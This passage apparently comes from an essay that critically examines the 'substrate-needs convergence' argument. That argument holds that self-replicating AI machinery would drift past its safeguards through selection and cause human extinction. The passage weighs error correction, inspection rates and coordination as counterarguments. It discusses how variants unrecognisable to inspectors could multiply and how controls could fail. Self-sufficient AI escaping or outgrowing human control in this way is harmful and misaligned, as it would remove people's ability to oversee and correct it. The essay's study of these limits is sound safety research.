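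Ellen replied that such abstractions are leaky. The concept of a circle never matches the exact shape of a real wheel, and the details it omits can interact chaotically and have large effects later. Those details can change the exact course of events, but a chaotic system can still stay within limits that people care about, as with weather and climate. A coarse description would fail only if the omitted details pushed the important quantities beyond any margin the designers could allow for. Ellen thinks this would eventually happen in machinery that keeps rebuilding itself, but the leakiness of concepts alone doesn't establish it.

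### Can correction keep up?

A delay is harmful only if the effect outgrows the available correction before the delay ends. In the peach example, that can happen after six days of inaction. Designers can allow more time for correction by detecting the effect sooner or slowing its growth. If the shops' responses had a gain below 1, the gap would stay limited even if nobody corrected it.

A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's summary of the argument, made this kind of objection to the claim about amplification. The reader argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a superintelligent AI could work well below the limit of its abilities and use the spare resources for backups, so that small errors cancel out instead of compounding. Because such protections take intelligence to build, the reader expected control to become easier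 as intelligence increased.

Petillo answered that the analogy leaves out two differences. The AI would shape events across the whole world, and it would not depend on the living world as people do. People have a strong reason to notice when they damage the conditions they need and to change course, but an AI with different needs would not be affected by that damage.

Another reply cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight. Inspections should have prevented it, and controls had been tightened after two earlier crashes. A model used for control has to be simpler than the world, and according to this reply, nobody can know in advance that it includes every detail that will matter. The example shows that strong controls can fail, but not that failures must build up until the whole system is out of control. Aviation continued after the accident, and the investigators had a specific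 fault to correct.

Ellen agrees that error correction works very well at the level of bits. If a computer stores three copies of each bit and takes the majority, an error rate of 1% per copy falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies to about 0.001%. Each added pair of copies divides the remaining errors by roughly thirty, so this kind of correction scales easily.

Copying errors can be caught because everyone knows what a correct copy is. Ellen argues that no such standard exists for a function the machinery has only just learned, because the safeguards were designed before anyone knew what the function would do. For the same reason, he limits the value of redundancy to systems that operate in stable conditions, such as aircraft with fixed software. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases, so that all three fail together once in a billion. If one case in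 ten thousand is a kind that none of the designers considered, and all three safeguards fail in those cases, the real failure rate is about a hundred thousand times higher.

This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it applies well below the level of self-sufficient AI. But in Balogh's water world, a network keeps learning and provably keeps its certified judgements. This disproves the claim that no self-modifying learning system can guarantee *anything* about its future decisions, which is how one of Ellen's readers summarised his position. Ellen called the summary a great paraphrase. The same reader had predicted that someone could build toy worlds like Balogh's, and asked what feature of the real world would make the problem unsolvable for every possible mind.

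Ellen answered that there is a "fundamental inequality" between control and natural selection. Control works only through what a system can sense, compute and act on, while natural selection works through the far larger set of all physical effects that influence whether a component persists. He added that anyone who disagrees must first show that the harmful pressures are simple enough for the system to model.

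Control could be far from complete and still be enough, as with the thermostat, so the comparison of sizes doesn't answer the question. Whether it would be enough depends on how quickly harmful components spread compared with how quickly the system finds and removes them.

### Would selection defeat the safeguards?

Landry and Ellen call the fourth and fifth steps *substrate-needs convergence*. It can happen without anyone wanting it. Some small dinosaurs had hair-like growths that later evolved into feathers, without the animals intending to fly. Similarly, components that happen to create conditions for making more of their kind will increase in number, whatever goals the AI was given.

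Computer hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, and factories need extreme heat and toxic chemicals to make it. Ellen therefore expects selection to favor conditions outside the narrow range in which humans can live. A capable AI might not notice the change, and Ellen compares it to a rat infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma*. The infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats and gets eaten, which passes the parasite to its next host. Landry estimates that selection in self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

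Selection requires components that vary, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates. A capable system might prevent one of these conditions. Suppose it makes a trillion copies of its components a year, and each copy has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of containing an uncorrected change. The chance of at least one such change in 500 years is then about 1 in 200,000. The system could also tightly control who may manufacture parts, or search for components that spread without permission, as an immune system searches for cancer.

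If an unauthorised kind of component multiplies by 5% a month and inspections remove 10% a month, its numbers fall by about 5.5% a month and it dies out. But inspections can also select for components with changes that inspectors can't recognise, because these keep multiplying while the recognisable ones disappear. At 5% a month, one such component becomes a million in about 24 years. Inspectors therefore have to find nearly every dangerous variant, or improve their methods as fast as the variants change.

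Ellen also argues that accurate copying doesn't remove variation, because the machinery learns new code from its surroundings and can't reproduce its hardware perfectly. He adds that safeguards that protect humans slow the machinery's expansion, so selection would act against them. He compares these safeguards to a faulty immune system that attacks useful gut bacteria.

The reader who had asked about toy worlds accepted that the pressure is real but doubted that it is irresistible. The reader gave the example of most Hindus in India, who have long chosen not to eat cows. An AI civilisation might likewise have a stable rule against exploiting the living world, and could protect that rule better than people protect their own. Ellen considered the comparison misleading because cows need almost the same environment as people, both benefit from living together, and a few thousand years is short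 in evolutionary terms. He argued that nearly all machines would have to follow the rule, because even a small part of the population that broke it could keep expanding.

The same exchange covered whether the machines might leave Earth. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some would go, but those that stayed would have the resources to themselves.

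These replies are strong when applied to competing machines with no authority over them, but weaker when applied to a system that can coordinate its parts, because it could stop a minority from expanding just as governments stop people from printing money. A reader who trusted this kind of coordination suggested that people could leave a capable AI, already aligned with their aims, to keep later AIs safe. Ellen responded that this was an expectation, not an argument, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims engineering can prevent extinction.

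One of Petillo's readers countered that if people can work out that an aligned AI would eventually become deadly, the AI could too, and would shut itself down if it cared about people. The reply was that this assumes the AI stays aligned long enough to act and has no other goal it would rather pursue. Both sides are guessing what a future AI would want, so the exchange gives little guidance on whether selection can be stopped.

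### What a proof of impossibility would have to show

Petillo's summary identifies the disputed step as the claim that the control needed to hold off selection always exceeds the control any system could have. Several readers agreed that this was the crux, but the summary leaves its proof out of scope. One of them asked for a link to the proof and was told there would be no point in moving to formal reasoning until people understood the argument's shape and premises. Ellen's own essay states that it includes no formal reasoning. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, nevertheless describes safe AI of this kind as "impossible in principle" and concludes that the only way to be safe is not to build it.

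The essay separates two claims that need very different proofs. The weaker claim is that nobody can ever guarantee the risk of extinction is below some acceptable percentage. The stronger claim is that the probability of extinction approaches 100% over time.

The weaker claim would follow if no trustworthy world model could cover machinery that keeps changing itself and its surroundings for centuries. The difficulties with unfamiliar functions and undetected variants make this quite plausible, though nobody has proved it. If true, it would by itself be a strong reason for caution, since a risk can be unacceptable even if disaster is far from certain.

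The stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one, or from the fact that the risk never reaches zero. If the chance of disaster were 10% in every century, disaster would become almost certain over time. If the chance started at 10% and halved each century as the system improved its safeguards, the total chance of disaster would be only about 19%. One reader suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Petillo said it doesn't, so its defenders need to show that the risk stays high, and on what timescale.

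Researchers at the June 2025 Limits to Control workshop hoped to make such questions precise. Less than three weeks later, on 2 July, Ellen updated the description of the field. It lists three things that researchers should still discover and verify: absolute limits on controlling fully autonomous AI, dynamics that exceed those limits, and impossibility theorems showing that long-term safety contradicts them. It also requires anyone verifying an argument to check that its premises fit the evidence and that each step follows.
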